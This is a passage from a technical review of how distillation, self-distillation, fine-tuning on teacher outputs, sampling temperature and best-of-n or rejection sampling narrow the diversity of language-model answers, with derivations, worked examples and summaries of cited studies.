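Luong and colleagues argue that small students do better when they don't have to match the teacher's whole distribution, which could explain why reverse KL is popular even if it reduces variety. The gradient of forward KL with respect to a token's score is q − p, the student's probability minus the teacher's, so every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 contributes, however unimportant. The gradient of reverse KL contains q as a factor, so training mostly ignores tokens to which the student gives almost no probability. For their smallest student, a GPT-2 model with 120 million parameters, average overlap with reference answers was 19.3 under reverse KL and 16.7 under forward KL. For the 1.3B student, the scores were closer, at 21.1 and 20.9.

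The difference between forward and reverse KL is also small in on-policy training on maths. Jin and colleagues compared the two on text generated by the 1.7B student. Reverse KL gave higher single-attempt accuracy on three of four benchmarks, by 0.6 to 1.3 points, and forward KL was 0.8 points higher on the fourth. Each gave the higher pass@8 on two benchmarks.

On-policy forward KL looked much worse in one of Zucchet and Linderman's evaluations. When they sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, forward KL reduced the student's accuracy on MATH500 below the base model's, especially with on-policy text, while reverse KL slightly improved it. A student with a wide distribution has many chances to sample a wrong token in a long solution. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the solution, only about 37% of 1,000-token solutions avoid such an error.

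Much of this damage was reversible. In a final evaluation, Zucchet and Linderman lowered the temperature to 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, excluded the least likely tokens, which together held 5% of the probability, and allowed longer answers. All twelve students beat the base model, scoring between 43.0% and 46.3% against its 42.9%. Forward KL had evidently not destroyed the student's ability to solve the problems. They didn't tune any of the runs for accuracy, so their results can't establish which divergence gives the better model. For a user who wants one reliable answer at temperature 1, though, the narrower student is easier to use.

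When a student is trained on its own text, the teacher's guidance becomes less reliable as answers get longer. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, let a 1.5B student begin solutions to AIME problems and had a 32B teacher finish them. The more the student had already written, the less often the teacher reached the correct answer and the flatter its next-token distribution became. In reverse-KL training, the reward for a token is log p − log q, where p is the teacher's probability for the token and q is the student's. When the teacher's distribution is flat, log p no longer distinguishes good tokens from bad ones. They conclude that the remaining signal reinforces the student's existing preferences, but the formula implies the opposite. If log p is constant, the reward is highest for the tokens the student rarely chooses, so training broadens the student's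 distribution, as in the limit that Zucchet and Linderman analyse. In either case, the reward has little to do with which continuation is correct.

### When the teacher is the same model with the answer

Self-distillation doesn't need a stronger teacher. The teacher is the same model as the student, or a slowly updated copy of it, with extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution. In the method of Hübotter and colleagues, the student writes several answers to a question and a checker marks them. The teacher's prompt then contains the question and one of the correct answers, and training moves the student's next-token distributions towards the teacher's. This gives the student feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives it a single score for the whole answer.

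This can favor common correct answers over rare ones, as Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, show with a derivation. Let p₀ be the model before training and let d be the correct answer in the teacher's prompt, which they call a demonstration. The teacher's distribution is p₀(y | d). The student q minimises the reverse KL to this teacher, averaged over demonstrations, plus a penalty for moving away from p₀:

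E_d[ KL( q ‖ p₀(· | d) ) ] + β KL( q ‖ p₀ )

Setting the derivative with respect to q(y) to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one, gives

log q(y) = ( E_d[ log p₀(y | d) ] + β log p₀(y) ) / (1 + β) + constant

Now define the pointwise mutual information between an answer and a demonstration:

i(y; d) = log( p₀(y | d) / p₀(y) )

It is positive if seeing d makes the model more likely to give y, and negative if it makes y less likely. Substituting it in and taking exponentials gives

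q(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp( E_d[ i(y; d) ] / (1 + β) )

This has the same form as the reward-tilted distribution from the first section, with average mutual information in place of the reward. The difference shows in the odds between two correct answers:

q(A)/q(E) = ( p₀(A)/p₀(E) ) · exp( ( E_d[ i(A; d) ] − E_d[ i(E; d) ] ) / (1 + β) )

The first section showed that A stays five times as likely as E when their rewards are equal. Mutual information cancels only if the demonstrations support A and E equally on average. They usually don't, because a more common answer also appears as the demonstration more often, and a model given one solution tends to write a similar one.

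To see the size of the effect on the five answers, suppose that a teacher given a demonstration repeats it half the time and otherwise answers as before. Suppose also that β is zero and that the model's own answers serve as demonstrations in proportion to their probabilities. One round of training to the optimum then raises the odds of A over E from 5 to 6.7 and lowers the effective number of answers from 4.28 to 4.04. The losses accumulate if the student becomes the next teacher and supplies new demonstrations. After five rounds, A has 68% of the probability, E has 2%, and the effective number is 2.6. Because all five answers are correct, the lost diversity is entirely among good answers.

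But the formula doesn't always reduce diversity. If each of the five answers is the demonstration equally often, the same imitative teacher lowers the odds of A over E from 5 to 3.8 in the first round. This suggests that varied demonstrations from an outside source might solve the problem, and Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this idea.

### The graph and science experiments

They used a task in which variety is easy to count. A model sees a graph whose nodes have names such as "heron" or "cherry" and must write a path from the start to a target shape. Each path runs through a chain of nodes from one category, such as birds or fruit, and more than one path is correct. In the training graphs, some correct paths have 11 nodes and others have 15, so a model can do well by learning only the short ones. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 16,000 graphs with self-distillation, with GRPO, and with GRPO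 plus a reward for using different categories, repeating each run with three seeds.

The self-distilled model did well on its first attempt but gained little or nothing from more attempts. Its 64 answers to a question covered the fewest categories of the three methods, while GRPO with the diversity reward covered the most. The self-distilled model had learned to rely on easy routes, so it failed completely on a harder test that removed a connection from the routes to one of the two targets.

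Nicolicioiu and colleagues replaced the teacher's demonstrations with correct solutions from GRPO models, using sets with different levels of variety. The students covered few categories however varied the demonstrations were, so uneven sampling of demonstrations can't be the whole explanation. The teacher may be unable to use an unusual solution to guide a student whose own attempt follows a different route, or reverse KL may narrow the student's outputs regardless of what the teacher has seen. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

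The second set of experiments used multiple-choice science questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The table gives averages over the four subjects, in percent, for 16 answers per question:

| Model | Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 | 6.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 | 22.0 |
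| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 | 6.4 |

Self-distillation gave a better first answer but gained less from repeated sampling. Averaging the losses from three teachers, each with a different demonstration, changed pass@16 by only 0.2 points. The pattern did not hold for Olmo on materials science, where the self-distilled model was ahead on both measures.

Lucky guesses may account for some of the gain from extra attempts on multiple-choice questions. In biology, the GRPO-trained Olmo model scored 50% with one attempt and 81% with sixteen, while the self-distilled one scored 53% and 56%. The graph task is better evidence, since a model is unlikely to guess a whole path.

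The derivation also assumes a fixed teacher, although the teacher can change in practice. Under that assumption, a larger β weakens the effect. Nicolicioiu and colleagues ran a small simulation with 100 possible actions and two equally rewarded groups of them, in which the teacher changed along with the student. Self-distillation collapsed onto one group at every β they tried, whereas GRPO kept both groups at any β above zero.

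### Self-distillation can also raise entropy too far

The choice of divergence strongly affects whether a self-distilled student loses token entropy. Zucchet and Linderman trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct on the chemistry questions. Their default setup used the Jensen–Shannon blend with a weight of 0.5 and a slowly updated teacher, and they changed one setting at a time. The default setup kept entropy stable. Entropy collapsed with reverse KL, and also when the teacher was always identical to the current student, because the teacher then lost entropy as soon as the student did. In a longer run with a 0.6B model on grade-school maths, pure forward KL was the only one of five weights that raised the student's entropy above its starting level.

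Too much entropy also causes problems. In *E²-OPSD*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied self-distillation with forward KL and a fixed teacher that is given the reference solution. The student's token entropy rose above the teacher's and stayed there, which they call entropy overshoot. They attribute it partly to the teacher, whose distribution is much less certain on the student's text than on its own, and partly to forward KL, which doesn't narrow a student distribution that is too wide. The equation for forward KL predicts a lasting gap because the student isn't given the solution and so can never match the teacher exactly. The remaining divergence at the optimum appears as extra entropy.

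The proposed remedy shows the teacher a solved problem similar to the current one, rather than the solution to the current one, so the teacher has less information that the student lacks. It also chooses the divergence token by token, using forward KL to widen the student's distribution when its entropy is at or below the teacher's, and reverse KL to narrow it when its entropy is higher. Tokens where the two entropies are nearly equal get little weight. The method improved average maths accuracy by up to 4.3 points over ordinary self-distillation with forward KL.

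A model's token entropy can overshoot even as its solutions become less varied. On the science questions, Nicolicioiu and colleagues found higher token entropy after self-distillation than after GRPO, but the self-distilled models gained less from repeated attempts. Because token entropy can be high while the ideas stay the same, correcting it token by token may make a student more accurate without restoring the solutions it no longer produces.

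## Why a teacher's text is narrower than the teacher

Students trained by ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's answers often give less varied answers than the teacher. This can happen even though such training minimises forward KL, which at its optimum leaves the student at least as varied as its target on average, because the target is the text the developer collected, not the teacher itself. If the developer samples the teacher only once for a prompt, the text includes one answer even when the teacher could give five.

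### Single-sample supervision

Training on a teacher's text goes back to sequence-level distillation, which Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush introduced for machine translation in 2016. Ideally, the student would minimise

−Σ p(y) log q(y)

where p is the teacher, q is the student and the sum runs over every possible answer. Minimising this sum also minimises forward KL, but it has far too many terms to compute, so developers usually collect one teacher answer y\* per prompt and minimise −log q(y\*) instead.

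The shortcut does no harm on average, because if y\* is a random draw from the teacher, the expected value of −log q(y\*) is the full sum. If the teacher answers 1,000 similar prompts once each, following the five-answer distribution from the first section every time, about 400 of the answers will be A and about 80 will be E. A student that treats the prompts as alike will learn those proportions and can reproduce them on every prompt.

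The student loses variety when it trains on the same data for several passes (epochs). It sees the same prompt with the same answer each time, and the loss on that prompt is lowest when the student gives y\* with certainty. Its effective number of answers is then 1, whatever the teacher's was. Partial memorisation also reduces the number: a student that gives the memorised answer half the time and otherwise follows the teacher has an effective number of about 3.0 on average, compared with the teacher's 4.28. A large group of such students, each trained on its own draw, would still give the five answers in the teacher's proportions, but each student's answers would be less varied than the teacher's.

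Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, study variation within one student and between students. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on biomedical questions, sampled one answer per question, and trained ten copies of the smaller DistilGPT2 on the results. They then drew 1,000 responses from each model and projected them onto a single axis. In their plot, the student's responses are visibly closer together than the teacher's, but they don't quantify the lost variance.

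Cui and Pei also prove that students are narrower than the teacher on average, but the proof assumes most of its conclusion. It assumes that the average of many students' distributions has no more entropy than the teacher's distribution. Averaging distributions never lowers entropy below the average of their individual entropies, so the students must also have no more entropy than the teacher on average. Cui and Pei tested the assumption using the variance of embeddings as a stand-in for entropy, and it held on at least 99.96% of prompts.

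In another experiment in the same paper, however, twenty students trained on one fixed set of teacher answers varied slightly more than the teacher. Cui and Pei explain that a teacher with fixed outputs has no entropy during training, so the theorem doesn't apply. But every student that sees one answer per question is also trained on fixed outputs, including those in the first experiment. How much a student varies can't depend on whether other students receive the same answers or fresh ones. The GPT-2 results are therefore weak evidence that single-sample training narrows a model, even though the argument about repetition is sound.

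### Falling pass@k during fine-tuning

Models fine-tuned on reasoning tasks provide stronger evidence. In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that pass@1 improved during supervised fine-tuning while pass@k rapidly got worse. Neither reinforcement learning nor self-improvement afterwards restored pass@k. They attribute the early drop to fine-tuning concentrating probability on a single reasoning path and final answer for each test question. The effect therefore extends beyond the training prompts.

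Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and after fine-tuning it always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 40% to 50%, but its pass@8 falls from 98% to 50%, because it no longer produces the correct answers it sometimes gave on the other half.

Some of those answers may still be recoverable. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), Dang and colleagues estimated the best possible pass@k with an oracle that adds up the probability of all reasoning paths leading to the same final answer, then submits the k most probable answers once each. For example, if the correct answer to a maths problem has a 15% probability and is among the model's three most probable answers, three random samples include it only 39% of the time, while the oracle's three guesses always do. The usual sampling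 methods, such as changing the temperature or excluding unlikely tokens, fell short of the oracle by tens of percent.

These results concern fine-tuning on reasoning data in general. They don't establish that a teacher's solutions narrow a model more than human solutions would.

### Sampling temperature

A developer who lowers the temperature when collecting the teacher's answers narrows the text before training begins. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, is the limit as T approaches zero. If a single token decides between the five answers, the collected text has these proportions:

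| Sampling | A | B | C | D | E | Effective number of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T = 1.0 | 40% | 25% | 15% | 12% | 8% | 4.28 |
| T = 0.8 | 45% | 25% | 13% | 10% | 6% | 3.96 |
| T = 0.5 | 60% | 24% | 8% | 5% | 2% | 3.01 |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

At T = 0.5, A is 25 times as likely as E instead of five times. In longer text, the temperature applies to every token, so this loss of diversity recurs wherever answers could diverge.

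Developers have good reason to use a low temperature because it also removes many of the teacher's mistakes. In *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, Cha and Cho (2025) argue that giving up diversity for fewer mistakes is why distillation helps small models. Their first example is a toy distribution with eight separate clusters and a student that can represent only one. If the student is trained directly on the data, it centres itself on the empty space between the clusters, and most of its samples resemble nothing in the data. It covers a few clusters well and ignores the others when it is trained on a teacher that concentrates on one region.

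They then tried the same thing with language models. A SmolLM2 model with 1.7 billion parameters served as the true distribution p\* and wrote ten million texts, all beginning with the word "The". Cha and Cho trained a 360M teacher from scratch on these texts, sampled ten million new ones from the teacher at each of four temperatures, and trained a 135M student on each set for one epoch. They scored the students on two measures:

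precision = average of log p\*(y) over texts y that the student writes

recall = average of log q(y) over texts y that the 1.7B model writes

The student has high precision if its text is likely under the true distribution, and high recall if it assigns enough probability to everything the true distribution produces.

| Source of the student's training text | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
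| 1.7B model directly | −5.60 | −4.01 |
| Teacher, T = 1.0 | −4.52 | −4.05 |
| Teacher, T = 0.95 | −3.73 | −4.09 |
| Teacher, T = 0.875 | −2.24 | −4.24 |
| Teacher, T = 0.8 | −0.79 | −4.35 |

Putting a teacher between the true distribution and the student reduced recall by 0.03 at temperature 1.0. Lowering the temperature to 0.8 reduced it by another 0.30, about 90% of the total loss. The student was trained on ten million continuations of the same prompt, once each, which avoids the problem of having only one sample per prompt. When the text represents the teacher that well, distillation itself hardly reduces coverage.

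Cha and Cho interpret precision as sample quality, but it also rises when the student simply becomes more predictable. Splitting it up in the same way as reverse KL gives

−precision = H(q) + KL(q‖p\*)

Since KL divergence can't be negative, the entropy of the student trained at T = 0.8 is at most 0.79 nats. If the scores are averages per token, as their size suggests, that limit is equivalent to choosing among about 2.2 equally likely tokens at each position. A student that kept repeating one very common sentence would score well on precision, so some of the apparent gain in quality may just reflect the loss of diversity. The experiment covers only pretraining. Cha and Cho expect the same pattern in post-training but have not tested it.

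### Teachers that are already narrow

Even at temperature 1.0, the text can only represent the teacher as it is now, and most teachers have already been through post-training. If post-training has sharpened a teacher from 4.28 effective answers to 3.01, sampling it at T = 0.5 reduces that further to 1.68. In this example, sampling at T = 2 would exactly undo the sharpening. With a real teacher, it would also make mistakes more common, and it couldn't bring back answers whose probability is practically zero. Cui and Pei found that raising the teacher's temperature from 0.5 to 2.0 increased the average distance between a student's answers to the same question only from 0.666 to 0.686.

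The team behind the Olmo 3 comparison had earlier found a large loss of diversity after training on a teacher's text. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, adapted Llama-3.1-8B from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news articles. In one method, which they call pseudo-labelling, a larger teacher model summarised the articles. The student either imitated these summaries directly or also went through preference training, with the teacher's summary marked as better than the original human one. To measure diversity, the researchers drew 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and averaged the distances between their embeddings:

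| Training | Diversity |
| --- | --- |
| Supervised, human Reddit summaries | 0.46 |
| Supervised, human Reddit and news summaries | 0.31 |
| Teacher's news summaries, offline methods | 0.07–0.08 |
| Teacher's news summaries, reinforcement learning | 0.22–0.25 |

The comparison with 0.31 is fairer than the one with 0.46, because both models in it were trained on news, but the loss is still about three quarters. Imitation may not account for all of it, since the offline methods include preference objectives such as DPO. Some of the loss may also be desirable, because summaries of one article should agree on the facts, and the students trained on the teacher's text contradicted themselves less.

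Karouzos and colleagues also found a template in the student's writing. Its summaries of unrelated articles began with "The article discusses", went on to what the author argues or advises, and ended with a recommendation. An exact search found this pattern in about 10% of the student's summaries and 10.5% of the teacher's, but in only 0.2% of those that people wrote. The similar rates in student and teacher are expected from forward KL, and they show that this narrowing was already present in the teacher before distillation. We can't tell whether the same is true of the fall in diversity to 0.07, because that comparison is between students and doesn't include the teacher's diversity.

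More text from the same teacher would probably not have helped much. The supervised student won about 84% of comparisons against the human references whether it was trained on all the synthetic summaries or only 10% of them. An AI judge picked the winners from one pair of summaries at a time, so it could not detect that the student kept using the same template.

### Few teachers

With a single teacher, one model's habits set the proportions of the whole dataset. A second teacher helps only if its habits differ, because the entropy of a mixture equals the average entropy of its parts plus a term that grows with the difference between them. Suppose two teachers each have an effective number of 3.01, but the first gives A most often and the second has the same probabilities in reverse order, so it gives E most often. A dataset drawn equally from both has an effective number of 4.46. If both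 teachers gave the answers in the same proportions, the number would stay at 3.01.

Real teachers are probably closer to the second case. Artificial Hivemind found that answers from different models were nearly as similar to each other as answers from one model. Olmo 3's Think models have two teachers from different companies, but those teachers may still solve problems in similar ways. Filtering the teachers' samples, which many developers also do, can narrow the text further.

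### Fine-tuning can also add variety

None of this means that fine-tuning always narrows a model. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with the human answers used to train them and found that diversity could move in either direction. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

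C(p) = Σ p(y)²

The collision probability for the five answers is 0.266. Its inverse, 3.76, is another effective number of answers, which gives common answers more weight than the entropy version does. The collision ratio R divides the model's collision probability by the target's. R is above 1 when the model repeats itself more than the target does, and below 1 when the model is too varied.

The first human data came from three large opinion surveys, two American and one international. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for that group's answer to a survey question. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to 1. After about 3,000 training examples, all four models were within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. They had also learned the right answers, not just the right amount of spread. The median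 gap between the model's and the respondents' answer shares, measured by total variation, fell from between 0.32 and 0.76 to between 0.06 and 0.11. (Total variation is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal.)

Fine-tuning on a small dataset could make the ratio worse, however. On one of the American surveys, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio was 0.99 before fine-tuning, rose to 2.22 after fine-tuning on a small sample, and returned to about 1 only with more data.

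A second test used human solutions to programming problems. Whole programs are almost never identical, so Skobelev and colleagues compared the programs' structure instead of looking for exact matches. Before fine-tuning, two of the models were too varied and two were too uniform, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. After fine-tuning on the full dataset, all four ratios were closer to 1.

Their analysis also explains why small samples tend to narrow a model. Averaged over many training runs,

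E[C(q)] = C(p) + V + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b

Here V is the variance of the model's probabilities between runs, summed over answers, and b is the difference between the average run and the target. The terms V and ‖b‖² can only make the model more repetitive. The last term can be negative, for instance when the model starts with its probability spread too thinly, and it may outweigh the other two. In an extreme case, a student memorises one answer per prompt. Its average over many runs equals the teacher's distribution, so b is zero and all the excess repetition comes from variance. For the five answers, V is 0.734, which raises the collision probability from 0.266 to 1.

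With enough data from the target, the difference should shrink, because

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

A student with a forward KL near zero therefore can't be much narrower than its target. The bound is weak for long answers because the KL adds up over tokens. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 1 nat over 100 tokens, and the bound then allows a difference of 1, the largest possible.

These experiments are good evidence that the fine-tuning objective doesn't inherently favor uniform answers, but their targets were answers from many people, often many answers to the same question. If the target were a narrow teacher's text, a ratio of 1 would mean that the student had become equally narrow.

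### Remedies in the data

Sampling the teacher several times per prompt is the most direct remedy. In the five-answer example, E has an 8% chance of appearing in one sample and a 34% chance of appearing in five, but it takes 28 samples to bring the chance to 90%. If a student memorises k independent samples in the proportions in which they occur, its expected excess in collision probability is

(1 − C(p)) / k

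Five samples therefore remove 80% of the excess that comes from memorising one, even though rare answers will often still be missing.

The experimental support is mixed. Cui and Pei trained students on one, three or five teacher answers per question. With more answers, the students' variability tracked the teacher's more closely across questions, with R² (the share of variation that a straight line explains) rising from 0.071 to 0.138. But the average distance between a student's answers fell slightly, from 0.678 to 0.657, so the students did not become more varied overall.

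Training for fewer epochs also helps preserve diversity, but *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* reports that early stopping involves a trade-off between pass@1 and pass@k, as does raising the sampling temperature. Averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint improved both scores on several maths datasets, and the averaged models also gained more from later reinforcement learning. Repeating the training data may reduce diversity less when the data already contain many answers to each prompt. In the survey experiments, models trained for three epochs on the largest datasets still had median ratios between 0.99 and 1.02.

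The argument for using more teachers is mainly mathematical. A mixture of their answers is more varied than the average teacher's answers, but only if the teachers disagree. If each teacher answers a different share of the prompts, the student still has only one answer per prompt to memorise. Having every teacher answer every prompt avoids this, but the developer then has to collect several times as many answers.

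## How selecting samples by score narrows a model

Developers can filter a teacher's answers before training on them, and they can do the same with answers that the student wrote itself. This is rejection sampling. It needs a way to score answers but no stronger model, and one round has four steps:

1. Sample n answers to each prompt from the current model.
2. Score each answer with a program, a reward model or an AI judge.
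3. Keep the answers that pass, or only the highest-scoring one.
4. Fine-tune the model on the answers kept.

The new model can then generate the samples for another round. A model that fits the kept answers exactly produces them in the same proportions, so in this ideal case any loss of diversity comes from step 3.

### Pass/fail filters

A perfect filter accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. If a share s of the samples passes, the new probability of a correct answer is

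q(y) = p(y) / s

This filter divides the probability of every correct answer by the same number, so their ratios don't change and A remains five times as likely as E. In the first section's example, where ten wrong answers took up half the samples, the effective number of answers after filtering is 4.28.

Real filters are less neutral between methods. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-7B model on its own solutions to geometry problems, keeping only finished solutions of acceptable length with the right final number. A length limit rejects more solutions from methods that take more writing. If 95% of A's solutions passed such a filter but only 60% of E's did, the odds of A over E would rise from 5 to 7.9 in one round and to about 50 after five.

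A check on the final answer also accepts solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so some of the variety it preserves is among flawed solutions. Yue and Qu gave GPT-5.4 one solution with the correct number for each of 195 problems and asked whether the derivation followed from the given facts. It accepted 12. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked, although about 12% of the rejections depended on details that the problem text left unclear. These were selected solutions to hard problems, so the rate may not apply elsewhere.

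### Best-of-n

Best-of-n compares n answers to the same prompt and keeps only the one with the highest score. A developer can do this every time a user sends a prompt, but *Faster WIND* (2024) notes that drawing n samples each time takes a lot of computation. Best-of-n distillation instead trains the model to give the highest-scoring answers directly.

Suppose a scorer ranks the five answers from best to worst with no ties. Let F(y) be the total probability of y and everything ranked below it. The best of n samples is y with probability

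q(y) = F(y)ⁿ − ( F(y) − p(y) )ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no sample ranks above y, and the second is the chance that every sample ranks below it. At n = 4, the result depends heavily on the order of the ranking:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Effective number of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before selection | 40% | 25% | 15% | 12% | 8% | 4.28 |
| Scorer ranks A first, E last | 87.0% | 11.5% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.004% | 1.55 |
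| Scorer ranks E first, A last | 2.6% | 15.3% | 23.1% | 30.7% | 28.4% | 4.22 |

A scorer that favors the model's most common answers cuts the effective number of answers by almost two thirds in one round. The number hardly falls when the scorer favors the model's rarer answers, because selection then replaces one uneven distribution with another. AI judges may be closer to the first case, for reasons explained in the section on judge-student similarity.

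Best-of-n can lower an answer's probability by a much larger factor than it can raise it. An answer can be selected only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its original probability. Best-of-4 therefore can't make any answer more than four times as likely. But the lowest-ranked answer, E, is selected only if all four samples are E, so its probability falls from 8% to 0.004%, a factor of about 2,000.

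### The KL bound

However unusual the scorer, best-of-n can move a model only so far from where it started. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the bound

KL(q‖p) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 1.84 nats for n = 16. The formula contains neither the scorer nor the model. To see why, replace each answer's score by its percentile u among the model's own answers. Without ties, the percentile of a random sample is uniform between 0 and 1, and the percentile of the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over winners. That equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n. Ties can only reduce the KL.

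A model can lose diversity even when the KL is low. In the table, the KL is 0.55 nats for the scorer that agrees with the model and 0.60 nats for the one that disagrees, but the second distribution kept far more of its diversity. The perfect filter that removed ten wrong answers has a KL of log(1/s), or 0.69 nats, which is above the limit for best-of-4 even though the filter removed no good answers.

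The KL divergence in the other direction, KL(p‖q), penalises dropped answers more heavily. Its bound is n − 1 − log n, which is 1.61 nats for n = 4 and 12.2 nats for n = 16. For the two scorers it is 1.37 and 0.94 nats, so it at least ranks them in the right order.

For real text, nobody can list all the possible answers to compute these sums. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) therefore estimates the first KL from the probability of the winning answer, ε. Its simpler estimator is log( (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε ), whose average is never below the true KL. This estimator overestimates the KL by about (n − 1)/n when the winning answers are rare, so the paper proposes a second estimator to correct this.

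### Repeated rounds

*BOND* (2024) points out that best-of-n applied to a best-of-n distribution is the same as best-of-n². The best of four winners, each the best of four samples, is the best of all sixteen. If the model fits the winners exactly, M rounds therefore equal one round of best-of-nᴹ from the original model. For the five answers, the effective number falls as follows:

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single round | Scorer agrees with the model | Scorer reverses the model |
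| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 4.28 | 4.28 |
| 1 | best-of-4 | 1.55 | 4.22 |
| 2 | best-of-16 | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| 3 | best-of-64 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

How closely a scorer's ratings match the model's existing tendencies determines how fast the model loses diversity, but repeated selection reduces diversity whether they match or not. If the scorer favors outputs the model rarely produces, one round of selection shifts the model largely toward those outputs. Further rounds then narrow the model as they would with a scorer that matched its tendencies from the start.

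*BOND* uses this property deliberately. It keeps n small, for example at 2, which makes training more stable and reduces the compute it needs. It distils the better of two samples from a copy of the model that it updates during training. Ten exact rounds of best-of-two are equivalent to best-of-1024, with a KL bound of 5.9 nats. A real model doesn't fit each round exactly, so the equivalence is only a guide to how quickly the effect of selection can build up.

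### What a small sample leaves out

These formulas describe the average over unlimited samples. With four samples per prompt, E is absent 72% of the time. The model then gets no training signal for E on that prompt, and E's probability falls as the model learns to give the kept answers more often. This happens even with a perfect pass/fail filter.

The losses accumulate over rounds. In the extreme case from the previous section, a model memorises the k kept samples for each prompt in their exact proportions. If C is the collision probability, each round then multiplies 1 − C by 1 − 1/k on average. For the five answers and k = 4, C rises from 0.266 to an average of 0.83 after five rounds, which gives an effective number of answers (1/C) of about 1.2. Geneticists call the same process drift, where small populations lose gene variants by chance even though selection favors none of them. Actual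 models lose diversity more slowly because they also learn from similar prompts on which E did turn up.

Repeatedly training models on earlier models' samples can reduce diversity even without a selection step. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained a small model on 10,000 true logical expressions, such as "not ( True and False )". They sampled 10,000 expressions from it, trained a new model from scratch on those, and repeated this for 50 generations. The share of true expressions first fell by about 20%, then rose to 100% by the sixth generation, although nobody had filtered out the false ones. Diversity, measured as the average number of edits needed to turn one expression into another, fell until every sample was the same by generation 39. When they replaced only a tenth of the data in each generation, diversity still fell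 by 68% over 50 generations.

Briesch and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which probably explains much of this result. Each new generation learns the sharpened distribution, and sampling sharpens it again. If every model learned its training distribution exactly, ten generations would be equivalent to sampling the first model at a temperature of about 0.11. The experiment is better evidence about repeated low-temperature sampling than about drift. Developers who run several rounds of rejection sampling at a temperature below 1 lose diversity to this sharpening as well as to the selection.

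### Where repeated selection ends

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove where such a loop ends up. They had image generators in mind, which often show a user four pictures and let the user pick one. In their model, someone sees K samples and chooses sample k with probability

exp( r(xₖ) ) / Σⱼ exp( r(xⱼ) )

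where r is the reward. This is softer than best-of-n because a worse sample sometimes wins. The next model trains only on the chosen samples, and the loop repeats.

As K grows without limit, one round multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r) and rescales. After t rounds, the result is the reward-tilted distribution from the first section with β = 1/t. Ten rounds are thus equivalent to reinforcement learning at β = 0.1, and matching β = 0.001 would take a thousand. With few samples to choose from, each round changes the model less, because it can multiply an answer's probability by at most K.

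The theorem says that the loop converges to the original distribution restricted to the answers with the highest reward:

p∞(y) = p₀(y) / P₀(top reward) if y has the top reward, and 0 otherwise

The proof makes four main assumptions: the reward has a maximum, the starting model has a nonzero chance of giving an answer that reaches it, the reward function stays the same in every round, and each new model exactly fits the distribution of chosen samples. The last assumption rules out limited model capacity and the sampling error described in the previous subsection.

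Ferbach and colleagues conclude that the learned distribution will lose diversity, but in the formula the loss depends on which answers tie for the highest reward. If every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong one gets 0, all the correct answers tie, and the loop ends with the five of them in their original proportions. If only A and E tie for the highest reward, the limit is 83% A and 17% E, an effective number of 1.57. If there are no ties, only the highest-scoring answer remains. Reward models and judges that give fine-grained scores rarely produce exact ties, so the theorem predicts far more collapse for them than for a program that checks answers.

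Each round gains reward by using up the differences in reward between samples. Ferbach and colleagues show that the average of exp(r) rises by at least

( (K − 1)/K ) · Var( exp(r) ) / exp( r_max )

so improvement stops only when all the model's answers earn the same reward.

Adding original data in each round prevents complete collapse. If half of every training set comes from a fixed reference distribution and the model fits the mixture exactly, each answer keeps at least half of its reference probability, so E's probability can't fall below 4%. The average reward still rises above its starting level. The experiments behind these results used simple synthetic shapes and small images, not text.

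### When the people choosing disagree

The theorem assumes that everyone who chooses answers has the same reward function. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, add random differences in taste. Without reference data, the loop still converges, but now to the answers with the highest exp(reward) averaged over those differences, so disagreement does not preserve variety in this model.

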